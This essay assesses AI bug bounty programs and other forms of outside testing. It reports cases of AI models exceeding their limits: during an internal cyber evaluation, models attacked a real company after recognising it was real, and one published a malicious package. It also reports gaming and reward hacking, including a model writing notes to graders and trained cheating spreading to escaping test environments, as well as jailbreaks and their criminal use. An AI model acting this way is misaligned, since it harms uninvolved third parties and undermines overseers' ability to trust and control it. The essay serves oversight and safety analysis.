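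The models' task was to find hidden information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It continued even after recognizing in its written reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

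Among outsiders, the victims had the best chance of noticing, but the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything. The Python library's security software removed the malicious package automatically, though its staff probably had no way to tell that an AI model had written it. A bounty hunter would have had even less evidence, because the transcripts were private. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that public versions have. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behavior, so someone testing the public product probably could not have reproduced it.

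Even Anthropic, which had access to the records, took about three months to find the earliest incidents, which dated from April. The company acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally run automated reviews after the fact, and on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. It found the incidents only once it decided to search all the records.

OpenAI's clause on harmful agent actions would almost certainly not cover a similar incident at OpenAI. A break-in at a real company easily counts as material harm, but the program also requires an active product and a flaw that an attacker can abuse. A model in an internal test is not an active product, and nobody was directing these models to attack real companies. The clause would fit better if a customer's Codex agent attacked a stranger's server while trying to finish an ordinary job. The customer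 would have the agent's log and could repeat the task against her own server. The only remaining obstacle would be the lack of an attacker. OpenAI should drop the attacker requirement for agents, because a break-in harms a company whether or not anyone intended it.

For now, the public mostly depends on developers to disclose such incidents, and they don't always do so quickly. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes a breakout in the spring that went unreported and led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. In September, OpenAI said it was reviewing how it reports such cases and would share a reporting framework.

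### Harm that builds up

Dozens of US state attorneys general wrote to 14 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, after a year of mental-health incidents linked to chatbots, some involving suicide or violence. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry*, the attorneys general demanded safeguards against "delusional outputs" and called for outside audits of the models.

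A bounty report is a poor way to document this kind of harm. A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a man's false belief one night, but not whether he would have become just as ill without the chatbot or how many other users are in the same position.

A developer can answer both questions by comparing large groups. Suppose it changes how its model responds to users who seem to be losing touch with reality, and gives the new version to a random half of two million users. If 1,500 people on the old version show signs of a crisis that month, compared with 1,200 on the new one, the change has almost certainly helped. An outsider who recruited 50 volunteers for each version would most likely see no crises in either group, and would also be experimenting on vulnerable people without the supervision that a hospital or university would require.

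Bias is easier to test from outside because a researcher can invent the users. Suppose a hiring assistant recommends an interview for 50% of applications with names from one ethnic group, and for 46% of otherwise identical applications with names from another. A researcher would need about 2,400 applications per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A script could send all of these, nearly 5,000 in total, in an afternoon if the account's rate limit allowed it. But triage staff would have to repeat the whole experiment to confirm the result, whereas they could confirm a faulty invoice page by following the researcher's steps once. A bounty program could pay for such studies if it accepted a statistical result as proof and published the required sample size.

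Dependence on a chatbot is much harder to fit into a bounty, because invented users can't become lonely.

### Models that outsiders can't reach

Some failures occur before a model becomes a product. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, after noticing that the model had learned to appeal to possible graders, writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, including some that a model could pass by cheating.

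These discoveries matter for safety because cheating can spread to other behavior. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not behave nearly as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. A bounty hunter could discover that a released model cheats, but not which training tasks taught it to cheat.

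A developer may also use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Staff may give it access to code and computing systems that customers' agents can't reach, so an internal failure could be worse than a public one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) surveyed companies about their internal deployments and about outside testing before release. The survey is a useful check, but it relies on what companies choose to disclose.

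Private bounties can partly close this gap. Anthropic has already let outsiders attack classifiers before deploying them, and a developer could offer a small, vetted group an unreleased model on the same terms. This would help the developer find jailbreaks early, at some risk of leaks. The testers would still not learn how the company's own staff use the model, or what happens when thousands of copies of it work on the company's code.

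### Finders who keep their methods

People who want to misuse a model have little reason to report a working jailbreak to the company that will block it, and no realistic prize would persuade a terrorist group to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that one such group, Boko Haram, trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks.

Criminals are more sensitive to price, but they can earn more by keeping a jailbreak secret than by reporting it. A gang that uses one to extort $200,000 from a company makes far more than even Anthropic's $35,000 biology prize, and it can reuse the method until someone notices. The official reward for a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 is zero. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic itself has argued that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.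 By that reasoning, Anthropic should pay for serious cyber jailbreaks too.

Bounties can still hurt attackers when a tester independently finds a method they use. This may have happened with Fable 5. Fortune (2026) cited a report by the news outlet Semafor, based on unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. If so, Amazon's report took the technique away from people who would never have disclosed it. But an attacker who has several methods loses only the ones that testers also find.

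To catch what crowdsourced testing misses, developers have to watch how people use their models. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including business customers' data, to look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. This can reveal methods that no tester has thought of, but it also reduces customers' privacy.

### The case for bounties

None of these gaps is a reason to close the bounties, and the Fable 5 case is a good argument for involving more kinds of people. Amazon's researchers reported within days something that thousands of hours of organized testing had apparently missed, perhaps because they approached the model as software maintainers. A public program attracts people with many other backgrounds, and the developer doesn't have to guess which will matter.

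Bounties also continue after launch. Anthropic lists "continuous assessment" among the purposes of its biology program. Fable 5 got a new classifier three weeks after its release, so any test completed before June 9 covered a system that is no longer in use. Participants in a standing program can test each new version when it is released, while an institute or auditor usually has to arrange another evaluation.

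The strongest argument for bounties is that people will find jailbreaks with or without them. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can report it, keep it private or post it, and many jailbreakers post their methods on X. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A less patient person might have published the method to force a response.

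A reporting channel works only if the developer responds to reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a security researcher's complaint that Anthropic ignores emails about flaws in its models. In July, the researcher and collaborators from CERT, the vulnerability coordination center, had described several ways around the company's safeguards. According to the article's headline, a jailbreak still works. This is one person's account, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise of round-the-clock monitoring.

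Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would take reports year-round, grade them, notify every affected developer and pay rewards from a common fund. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers, and he says that even with those contacts, companies dispute the severity of its findings and don't guarantee that they will act. A clearinghouse would reduce developers' control over grading. It would also hold working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal, so its security would need to be as good as the developers'.

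### What other testers can see

Internal staff, government institutes and outside auditors each have access that bounty hunters lack.

| Tester | What they can examine | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty hunters | Released products and occasionally new safeguards | No access to training, internal records or other users' conversations |
| Developer's own staff | Training records, unreleased models, test transcripts and patterns across all users | A stake in the result, and too many records to read |
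| Government institutes | Some models before release, and versions with fewer safeguards | Limited time, and access that often depends on the developer |
| Outside auditors | Any records and models the developer opens to them | The developer usually decides what to open and when |

Staff see the most, but they can still dismiss real problems. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes rejected automated warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

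Institutes can test what a model would do if its safeguards failed. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The model was running without cyber safeguards and had deliberately been given internet access. Bounty hunters could not have seen this in the public product. An institute may also know from intelligence agencies what real attackers are trying, which would help it choose its tests. Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and staff to work with the government's testers.

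Auditors are better able to check a company's account of its own failures. In July, Anthropic said it was talking to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, about reviewing its three incidents. METR would get all the transcripts and some access to the models involved. The review was still being planned at the end of August. Such arrangements are not yet routine. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, a grade whose description includes "little external input".

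The audits that the attorneys general want could be most useful for people harmed over months of conversation, because bounty hunters and government testers running short tests can't follow them for that long. Auditors would need to study conversations from many users over time, with names removed, and choose the sample themselves. If the company chose it, the auditors might never see the users who were doing worst.
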